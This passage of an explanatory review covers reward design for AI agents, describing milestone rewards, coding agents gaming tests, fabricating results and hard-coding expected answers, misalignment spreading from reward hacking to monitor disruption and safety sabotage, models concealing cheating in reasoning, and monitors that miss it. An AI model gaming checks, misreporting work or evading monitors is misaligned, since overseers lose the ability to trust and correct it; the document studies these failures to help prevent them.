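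Whether training encourages the idling depends on the other seven attempts. In the invented example below, each of the other failed attempts reaches only the first milestone, at step 2, and uses all 20 steps. Each successful attempt takes 10 steps, and every match has a similarity of 0.8. A positive value in the last column means training makes idling more likely.

| Successful attempts out of eight | Mean reward per step | Normalised reward for an idle step |
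|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | +2.27 |
| 1 | 0.16 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.25 |

If every attempt fails, training strongly encourages the agent to wait after the third milestone. The outcome reward corrects this only when enough attempts succeed. The rule about order doesn't prevent the waiting, because an idle agent isn't trying to match anything. The 20-step limit does cap the idle steps.

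Reducing λ over time doesn't help either when every attempt fails, because all the rewards, apart from any formatting penalties, are multiples of λ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A smaller λ does help if one attempt succeeds. By the hundredth round of the example with one success, training discourages idling.

The pseudocode also lets an agent count the last milestone more than once. After the agent reaches it, the program keeps comparing the agent's actions with that milestone and adds 1 to k for every match. An agent that had saved a contact with the wrong number could keep raising k by pressing "save" again. Early in training, the eighth extra press would earn 1.02, slightly more than an ordinary step in a successful attempt. This may be only a mistake in the pseudocode, since the main text defines k as the number of milestones achieved, which can't exceed K.

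If agents were rewarded for changes in progress instead of the level of progress, they would earn nothing for idling. *ZeroVLN* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that follows directions through buildings. It measures closeness as D/(D + d), where D is the starting distance to the goal and d is the current distance, and rewards increases in closeness. A robot that starts 10 metres away and moves to within 5 metres earns about 0.17. As with the potential-based bonuses of 1999, the robot loses the same amount if it goes back and earns nothing for standing still. It gets a separate reward only the first time it reaches the goal area.

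### A matching description on the wrong screen

ADMIRE is open to substitute satisfaction because it compares the milestone's text with a description of the agent's action and never checks whether the screen has changed as the milestone implies. Suppose the next milestone is "press the add button" and the agent's action is described as "tap the add button", but the tap lands on "delete". The program still counts a match. If this raises k from 1 to 2 out of 4, the mistaken tap earns 0.27 early in training, and every later step in the attempt earns 0.15 instead of 0.075.

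The rule about order gives some protection, because the description has to match the next milestone, not just any milestone. The final check also helps, because if the mistake leaves the task unfinished, the attempt fails and its steps miss the outcome reward of 1. But the final check doesn't remove the reward for the false match. And because the program has already moved on to the next milestone, the agent earns no bonus if it later presses the real add button.

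Placeholders create a similar gap. The milestone "Enter the name and number" matches whatever name and number the agent types, so an agent can save the wrong number and still reach all four milestones.

Zheng and colleagues tested the text matching on 500 human-labelled pairs of milestones and action descriptions. It was right 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for GPT-4o. They chose text matching despite its lower accuracy because it processed the pairs in 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took 780. The test measured how well the method handles wording, but not how often the described actions really happened.

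The judge model used for process rewards receives screenshots from before and after each action, and its instructions include an example of a tap that lands on "delete" instead of "add", so it could catch this mistake. However, using it more than doubled the training time per round, while ADMIRE added 13 per cent.

### Which parts of ADMIRE mattered

Zheng and colleagues also retrained the agent with one part of the reward changed at a time. Removing k/K from failed attempts hurt performance the most, even though this term also rewards idling. None of these experiments replaced it with a reward for changes in k/K, which might keep the benefit without rewarding idle steps.

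Adding k/K to the reward for successful attempts made the results worse, which supports rewarding only the milestone steps in those attempts. Keeping λ constant instead of reducing it over time did no harm and slightly improved the score on MobileMiniWoB++, from 61.1 to 62.0 per cent, so the reduction doesn't seem to be an important safeguard in practice.

The evidence for updating the milestones is mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter model, updated milestones did better than a fixed list written by people on AndroidWorld (44.0 against 41.4 per cent) but worse on MobileMiniWoB++ (61.1 against 63.0). In one task, deleting a note, the agent trained on a fixed list often reached the first two milestones but rarely the later ones. Zheng and colleagues think it had found a different route that the fixed list did not reward.

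### Filling in the form forever

When developers reward each step of a web task separately, an agent that earns a reward for filling in a field learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. Verma (2026) describes this failure in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs.

Verma gives no figures for this failure but compares it with one in a search agent. That agent's reward was a weighted sum of correctness and extras such as supporting its answers with evidence and keeping costs low. Its scores on the extras improved while its share of exactly correct answers fell, and the total reward looked good throughout.

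For the search agent, the fix was to make the extras depend on correctness. With F as a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the correct one, the new reward was

R = F + F × sigmoid(F) × extras

where sigmoid(F) = 1/(1 + e^−F). A completely wrong answer earns no extras, a half-right one earns 31 per cent of them, and a perfect one earns 73 per cent.

The equivalent for a web form is to reward the steps only if the agent completes the task. In an invented example, the form has five fields and the agent can take up to 40 actions. It earns a reward of 1 for submitting the form correctly and 0.1 for a field, under one of three rules.

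| What the agent does | Reward every entry | Reward entries only after a correct submission | Reward each field once, if the page holds the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in fields 40 times, never submits | 4.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fills in all five correctly, never submits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Types wrong values in all five, never submits | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fills in all five and submits correctly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
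| Fills in fields 39 times, then submits correctly | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

Rewarding entries only after a correct submission stops the agent from filling in fields forever. But Verma warns that this rule fails at the start of training. An agent that never submits correctly gets no reward whatever it does, just as it would with a sparse outcome reward, so it can't learn that entering the right values is better than entering the wrong ones.

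Verma argues that the agent can't exploit the step rewards once they depend on success, but the last row shows that an agent that has learned to submit can still earn more by repeating steps first. Preventing this requires a penalty for repetition or a rule that each field counts only once.

Verma recommends dividing the rewards into three groups:

- Rewards and penalties that always apply, even when the task fails. These cover correctly formatted actions, safety and repeated actions.
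- Rewards for progress that a program has confirmed on the page, such as a field that now holds the right value.
- Extras for efficiency or a good route, which apply only after success or confirmed progress.

The formula is roughly

R = outcome + format + safety − loops + g × extras

where g is a gate that opens when the agent succeeds or makes confirmed progress. Early in training, g can take values between 0 and 1. Once the agent succeeds some of the time, g should be either 0 or 1. Confirmed progress has no term of its own in this formula and only opens the gate. A developer who wanted the last column of the table would have to add one.

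By these standards, ADMIRE handles the start of training well because it rewards failed attempts. However, its milestones describe actions rather than confirmed changes to the screen.

The outcome check should cover the page, the values and the final state. Verma warns that if the program checks only that the agent submitted a form, the agent will learn to submit a form with any values in it. The agent should also train on a copy of the website, because while it is still exploring it might press a real "delete" button thousands of times.

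### Adding the rewards without a gate

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, a system for training many kinds of agent, simply add the outcome and step rewards together. A judge model looks at an action and what happened next, and votes on the action m times. With o as the outcome reward and rᵢ as each vote, the step earns

o + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Because the judge is shown the result of the action, it could detect a tap on the wrong button. But it can still approve steps in a failed attempt. If the votes range from −1 to +1, as they do elsewhere in the system, a unanimously approved step in a failed attempt earns 1, the same as a step in a successful attempt that the judge rates as neutral.

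The combined reward did better than the outcome reward alone in both settings where Wang and colleagues compared them. An agent that operated a computer screen scored 0.33 instead of 0.31 after 120 training steps, and one that used tools to solve competition maths problems scored 0.25 instead of 0.19 after 250. The gain for the screen agent is small, and the researchers measured it on the agent's training tasks. Running the judge also takes extra computing power.

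These results don't refute Verma's warning about sums. The judge scores whether an action helped, which is harder to exploit than a fixed reward for filling in a field. Even so, longer training might have exposed the judge's weaknesses.

### Milestones, traps and a second check

ADMIRE gets its milestones by having GPT-4o read successful attempts. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds them by counting visits to states, and it also learns from failed attempts. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the program combines the attempts into a map of the states they passed through, such as the pages of an online shop. A state that successful attempts visited is a possible milestone, while one that only failed attempts visited is a possible *trap* if several of them reached it or one kept returning to it.

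A milestone's score is the sum of three terms. The first is the success rate of attempts that passed through that state minus the success rate of all attempts, the second is the share of successful attempts that visited it, and the third is a quarter of a measure of how well connected it is. Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, and three of those four and one failure pass through a product page. Attempts through the page succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent overall, and 75 per cent of the successful attempts visited it, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0 before the connection term.

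The shop's opening page also scores 1.0. Every successful attempt visited it, but attempts that visited it succeeded no more often than average. A state can therefore score well even if reaching it isn't progress.

Qian and colleagues therefore check each milestone again. They test whether moving into that state brought the agent closer to success, and whether the move did better than other actions the agent tried from the same place. In the household game, a milestone that shows no local progress loses its whole score. In the shop, weakly supported milestones lose half their score unless at least half of the successful attempts visited them.

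Moves towards milestones then earn extra credit, and moves towards traps lose credit. This adjusts the credit assigned by GraphGPO, an existing method that gives more credit to moves that end fewer steps from success. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed.

| | Household game, unfamiliar tasks | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO alone | 91.5 | 74.8 |
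| With equally weighted milestones and traps | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| With milestones and traps weighted by score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| With weighting and the second check | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Adding milestones without weighing the evidence for them gave slightly worse results than using no milestones. The differences of a point or two are uncertain because Qian and colleagues trained with only one random seed, though they repeated the tests three times.

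The extra credit doesn't penalise moving away from a milestone, so in principle the agent could leave and return to earn more, as in the bicycle example. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't have the form the 1999 theorem requires. However, GraphGPO's own credit favours moves that end closer to success, which makes such a loop less rewarding.

Two attempts in the online shop show how hard it is to tell which step mattered. The task was to buy a green shirt in a youth fit, size extra small, for under $40. Both attempts opened the same $16.99 shirt and chose the right colour and size. One also chose the youth fit and succeeded. The other bought the shirt without choosing a fit and scored 0.9 out of 1, which did not count as a success.

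Qian and colleagues present the pair as an example of their method improving on GraphGPO. Their method gave more credit to the successful attempt's first search, which had the right price limit, than to the failed attempt's search for shirts costing $40 to $50. But both searches led to the same shirt, and the second attempt more likely failed because it didn't choose a fit. The method therefore seems to have rewarded a difference that didn't matter here.

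The successful attempt also took 28 actions, and most of them left the page unchanged. An outcome reward would reinforce all 28. ADMIRE tries to solve this problem by singling out milestone steps.

### Progress that doesn't last

An agent can legitimately reach a milestone and then undo the work, for example by creating the right contact and deleting it a few taps later. ADMIRE's k would not fall, so the remaining steps would keep earning credit for a contact that no longer existed.

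*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models lose progress during long tasks. Fifteen models used a command-line terminal to work on 77 tasks, such as repairing a data analysis or playing a game, for up to three hours each. A program scored their progress from 0 to 1 every 30 minutes.

In 65 of the 1,145 scored runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs involved games or puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position or overwrite a useful result. Lasting progress was more common, as 267 of the 693 runs that Li and colleagues compared with their 30-minute score went on to gain more than 0.05.

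Lost progress is therefore a limited problem in these tasks, but a reward at the 30-minute check would still have credited work that was later lost. A trainer could avoid this by measuring progress again at the end, for example by checking whether the contact is still on the phone, and taking back the reward for anything the agent had undone.

Even lasting progress can fall well short of the final outcome. In 30 of the tasks, the agent had to infer a hidden program's behavior from examples and write its own version. The average progress score was 0.653, while the average on a pass-or-fail test was 0.221. Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail scoring ignores a lot of useful work. That is a good reason to use progress scores for training or comparing agents, but a weaker reason to pay for progress, because a customer who needs a working program may have no use for one that is two-thirds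 right.

The agents' reports would be an even worse trigger for payment. When an agent announced that it had finished, the testing software checked its work and returned any work that failed. Runs that never passed accounted for 92 per cent of these announcements.

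## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

An agent's work is easiest to check automatically when it is a computer program. Developers write tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The Qwen team (2026) explains in *The Verification Horizon* how it turns old bug fixes into training tasks for its language models. It removes a fix that programmers made to a real project and keeps the tests that came with it. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. An agent then works on the broken version and earns a reward only if its fix passes the tests.

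Software also has to work on inputs that nobody tested, so passing the tests is only a milestone toward a working program. Suppose a calendar needs a function that identifies leap years, and the developer tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2026. Both programs below pass.

| Year | Right answer | Program A: yes if 4 divides the year | Program B: yes only for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (tested) | No | No | No |
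| 2024 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 (tested) | No | No | No |
| 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2100 | No | Yes | No |

Program A contains an honest mistake, because it overlooks the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The tests were an insufficient milestone for its author. Program B is an example of substitute satisfaction, because it copies the expected answers instead of calculating them. Adding a test for 2028 would catch only B, and adding one for 2100 would catch only A.

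Tests can also reject good work. The Qwen team found some tests that were unrelated to the task description and others that required a typo in the output. These faulty tests were much more common among tasks that the team's model never solved, so a developer can easily mistake a bad test for a hard problem.

In longer projects, tests can protect earlier progress. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents keep building on their own code, and most steps include repeated checks on features from earlier steps, so an agent usually can't earn a later reward by breaking something it built before. When the task is to speed up code, the reward is a score for correct output multiplied by a score for speed, so fast code that gives wrong answers earns nothing.

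### Shortcuts when an honest route exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents cheat on tasks they could complete honestly. Thirteen models processed data, searched computer logs, sped up slow code and reconstructed missing records. Their instructions did not mention cheating. One program outside the agents' environment recomputed the right answers, and another searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as using leaked answers, altering the scoring code or fabricating files to skip a step. In one run, an agent that had to train and evaluate a small statistical model invented plausible accuracy figures, and the visible checks accepted them.

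The table shows five of the models. The hard versions offer the same shortcuts as the standard ones but require more honest work, with a median of 23 actions instead of 12.

| | Tasks completed | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
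| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and their initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers and passed tests. The gap of 13.3 percentage points between them is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in all four kinds of task. Still, the models differ in all their later training, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

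Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needed the files from the one before. Cheating was rare in the shortest chains, rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts once they can no longer check their own work.

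This is plausible, but the sample is small. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the 13 models produced 65 five-step chains. The average cheating rate of 8.1 per cent at that length is about five of those chains.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Thaman had to decide which shortcuts counted as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) largely avoided this problem by altering tests to contradict the written specification. In the calendar example, the altered test for 2024 might expect "no". A "one-off" task changes one expected result. A "conflicting" task keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so an agent that always followed the instructions would score zero.

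GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on bugs in real projects, and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On short programming problems, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks. (All eight models in the study are now well behind the best.)

The wording of the instructions made a larger difference on the short problems than on the real bugs. On the short problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the conflicting tasks with looser instructions, and on 1 per cent with instructions to stop if it found a flawed test. On the real bugs, looser instructions raised its rate from 54 to 66 per cent.

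Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by asking for human help. This cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting bug tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, an agent that had correctly identified a bad test had to keep working and kept receiving failure reports.

A pass shows that the agent departed from the specification, but not why. *Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to prevent reward hacking, avoids faulty tests because contradictory instructions might simply confuse a model. An agent might take the altered test as evidence that the developer had changed the requirements. That seems a weak excuse when the instructions explicitly give priority to the specification, but it could explain some of the passes.

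### Large programs that only work in pieces

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied 30 larger projects, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents could see one set of tests, which mostly checked features separately. A hidden set combined the features as a real user would, without adding anything to the specification. Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as

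gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to grow with project size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small projects also had large gaps.

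In one database project, the agent's program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each kind of query, and the pieces couldn't work together. In another project, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Its program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it had stored the expected answers.

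The compiler case also shows how selecting programs by their test scores can do harm. The search procedure had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but it chose the fake because the fake scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues count both projects as reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. The database project is closer to a case of an insufficient milestone, because its agent built each feature but the features didn't form a database together. A large gap therefore shows that the visible tests overstated the program's quality, but it doesn't show that the agent cheated.

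Human supervision doesn't remove the gap either. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Most of the failures came from accepting invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a well-known collection of over 900 test programs, all of them valid, so none of them required the compiler to reject anything.

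### Do more capable models cheat more?

The three benchmarks give different results on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for more capable models. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard versions one never cheated and the other cheated 11.8 per cent of the time.

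Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each benchmark counts. Cheating on an impossible test takes skill, so a weak model may score low because it can't find a way to do it. SpecBench's gap includes ordinary failures to make a large program work, which are less common in stronger models. Thaman's results suggest that how developers train a model matters more than how capable it is.

The findings on task difficulty also conflict. The models Thaman tested cheated more on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. But Thaman made tasks harder by lengthening the honest work and left the shortcuts unchanged. In ImpossibleBench, a harder task can also make cheating harder, because the agent has to understand more code before it can satisfy the altered test.

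Evaluations by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, suggest that cheating remained common in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers an assessment in February and March in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. In these tasks, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026). Thaman had recorded a cheating rate of at most 1.2 per cent for the model's previous version on a different benchmark, so a low rate on one benchmark is poor evidence of a low rate on another.

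In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to Rogero, METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. The cheating made the tests less useful for evaluation as well as for training.

Asking a model not to cheat may not help much. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated 80 per cent of the time both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. The instructions that worked for Zhong and colleagues were more specific and told the agent what to do about a flawed test.

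### From coding tests to other misbehaviour

Training on exploitable tests could also affect how a model behaves outside coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their method. The Anthropic researchers first told a model about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents about them. They then rewarded it for passing coding tests on which those cheats worked, and finally tested its behaviour in unrelated settings.

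According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may generalise from doing bad things to being a bad model.

The Anthropic researchers reduced the spread with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but it is following instructions when it does. Developers then leave out the permission when they use the model.

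Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat during training. When invented documents replaced these instructions, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved on other tests, with two training runs for each model.

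| Test | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Framing a colleague | 65% and 39% | 25% and 15% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 4% and 10% | 9% and 15% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% and 7.5% | 1.5% and 1.5% |

The misbehaviour was serious on some tests and rare on others. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with versions that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. Overall misbehaviour clearly increased in the larger model, but the increase was less certain in the smaller one, whose comparison version had also become slightly worse.

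The replication also leaves the cause uncertain, because in two of its four models the invented documents alone increased misbehaviour before any training on the tests. The Anthropic researchers had not seen this. Golechha and colleagues did not mix ordinary text with the documents at that stage, which may have made their effect unusually strong. The models were also smaller than those at the leading companies, and a few easily memorised cheats may teach a narrower habit than a wide variety would.

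Evidence on giving permission is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues got no clear result from it. *Steering RL Training* found that it gave a small model modest and variable protection, but measured whether the model kept cheating at coding, not whether it misbehaved elsewhere. Rogero says that nobody understands well why permission works, and cites *Conditional misalignment* (2026) as evidence of gaps in the protection. That paper warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

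### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Cheating can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on short ImpossibleBench problems, each with one incorrect visible test. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, they could also read a record of their teammates' submitted code. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

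| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had usually rejected | 34% |

These rates come from three separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and they copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted in the record. The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, yet catching a cheat did not stop other agents from learning from it.

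Describing the trigger was enough to make many agents cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team record and weren't given that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The agents were responding to a rule they had read, so in this respect acceptance worked more like a payment than a training reward.

Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent.

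Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid found the same pattern in every other OpenAI model tested, but none of the 84 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 copied the accepted cheat, and all of them reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so the Opus 5.5 result may not hold in other settings or for other Claude models.

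The design also made cheating unusually attractive. No correct program could pass the faulty test, so agents who saw an accepted submission saw the only kind of code that could pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved programming. The results show how readily a visible cheat can spread, but not how often one would appear in a company's own team of agents.

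### Hidden tests and harder environments

Hiding the tests from an agent prevents it from copying their answers, and Zhong and colleagues found that this reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. But it also reduced performance on the ordinary tasks, because agents use test results to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance, though they could still tailor their code to the expected answers.

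A developer can let agents work with some tests and base the reward on others. Vaid proposes something similar for teams, marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would prevent many visible cheats from becoming examples, but the hidden tests would have to cover the right inputs. In Vaid's tasks, a program could return the wrong answer only for the one faulty test, and hidden tests on other inputs would accept it.

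Showing agents more realistic tests helps in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap in the database project fell from 35 to 9 percentage points. In the compiler project it grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed. Better tests can direct an agent's effort towards the right problem, but that problem may still be too hard for it to solve.

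Making the environment harder to exploit had a larger effect in Thaman's experiments. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and checked each step more strictly. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). The original environment followed common practice for public benchmarks, so many developers could probably make the same improvement with little effort.

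These protections address shortcuts that someone has already anticipated. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Securing only the test files would not have prevented these attacks.

### Monitoring the whole attempt

During training, the Qwen team also uses a program to check the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the sites it visited, and to reduce the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table gives average results on three collections of real bugs, with the totals added.

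| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without monitoring. But the team used the same monitor to train the model and to count the shortcuts, so if training taught the agent to cheat in ways the monitor missed, those attempts would appear in the first row as honest work.

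In Zhong and colleagues' study, language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on real bugs. Monitors missed some code that contradicted the specification because the agents claimed that it kept older software working.

*Steering RL Training* examined how accurate a monitor has to be to prevent cheating. A small model trained on coding problems with a loophole in the scoring ended up cheating 79 per cent of the time. Penalising every cheat kept the rate near zero. With a simulated monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one in three training runs, and the average rate was 15 per cent. A monitor that read the model's internal activity prevented the cheating completely, although it was only about 80 per cent accurate in training. A monitor's effectiveness may therefore depend more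 on which attempts it misjudges than on how many.

Reading an agent's written reasoning can also help detect cheating. In models with visible reasoning, 72 per cent of the cheating Thaman found came with an explicit justification, while the rest had none. However, Rogero and Vaid both cite OpenAI research in which models rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning kept cheating and concealed their intentions.

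### Does checking fall behind?

The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as coding agents improve. A good check has to run at scale, reflect what the user wants and resist exploitation, and the team thinks most existing methods manage only two of these. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Language models can judge more of it but are easier to fool. Human experts do better on both counts but can't review enough work.

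The team's training runs give some support to this argument. The team had removed several known sources of leaked answers, but agents found other ways to look up the answers. Without monitoring, the share of tests passed could stay high late in training while honest performance fell sharply. The team therefore keeps revising the monitor. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent studies recent attempts, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list of behaviour it penalises, which works only if the reviewing agent recognises the shortcut.

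SpecBench complicates the argument because stronger models produced programs with smaller gaps under the same kind of tests. But the two findings are compatible. Once every model passes the visible tests, those tests no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones, even if the best models are writing better programs than before. Developers then need harder checks to measure and reward further progress.

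The Qwen team suggests that the most faithful check on software is the person who asked for it. The team used a language model to label users' reactions in 125,528 records of engineers working with a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of reactions were neutral, 20 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. Satisfied users usually just moved on to the next request, but an engineer who moves on may also not have found a fault yet.

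## Rewarding each action by an overseer's judgement

Hidden tests and monitors protect a developer only against shortcuts that someone can recognise. An agent rewarded for a distant result might find a plan of many steps that its *overseer*, the person or model that judges its work for the principal, neither understands nor wants. Each step could look harmless and the result excellent. Some AI safety researchers therefore consider it more dangerous to reward outcomes than milestones. They would reward each action if the overseer judges that it makes sense before its results are known.

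Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reviewing scientific literature, made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022). The essay contrasts outcome-based systems, which developers tune until the final results score well, with process-based systems, which consist of steps people can understand and judge one at a time. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

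Ought argues that many important tasks have no usable outcome. Developers would have to wait thirty years to reward a forecast of a vaccine's thirty-year effects by its outcome, but they can tell within minutes whether a video feed has kept someone watching. If they train only on outcomes, AI will improve faster at holding people's attention than at long-range planning. Ought also argues that rewarding outcomes can be unsafe, because outcome measures are proxies and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise the measure by corrupting a sensor or an institution than by doing the work.

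Ought also explains why developers tend to end up rewarding outcomes anyway. A developer could build a research assistant from separate parts that write search queries, extract passages and summarise them. Tuning all the parts together on users' ratings would probably raise those ratings, but the parts would gradually stop doing the separate jobs that made the system understandable.

Some recent experiments support the worry about rewarding outcomes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model played a prosecutor and was rewarded almost entirely for moving a simulated juror towards conviction over three rounds. Training made it fabricate evidence more often, and its use of such strategies grew most when the juror was hard to persuade. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training language models directly on a flawed reward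 in simple grid worlds raised the reward but didn't improve their performance on hidden safety goals, and sometimes worsened it. An overseer could easily understand what had gone wrong in either case, but a plan that the overseer can't follow is a harder problem.

### How MONA assigns credit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method for that problem. It addresses only *multi-step reward hacks*, which they define as undesired strategies that earn a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough on its own. It does not address *single-step reward hacks*, which are single undesired actions that earn a high reward, such as flattering a user.

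Ordinary training credits the action at step i with its own reward and all the discounted rewards that follow:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA credits the same action with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Training is short-sighted (the "myopic" part) because no later reward flows back to the action. All the foresight has to come from the overseer.

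Suppose an agent must write a program that sorts a list. No reliable tests exist, so the agent first writes ten tests and then writes code to pass them. In the invented figures below, the agent's reward for the tests is the overseer's score, and its reward for the code is the fraction of the tests that the code passes. Rewards are not discounted.

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Share the code then passes | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
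|---|---|---|---|---|
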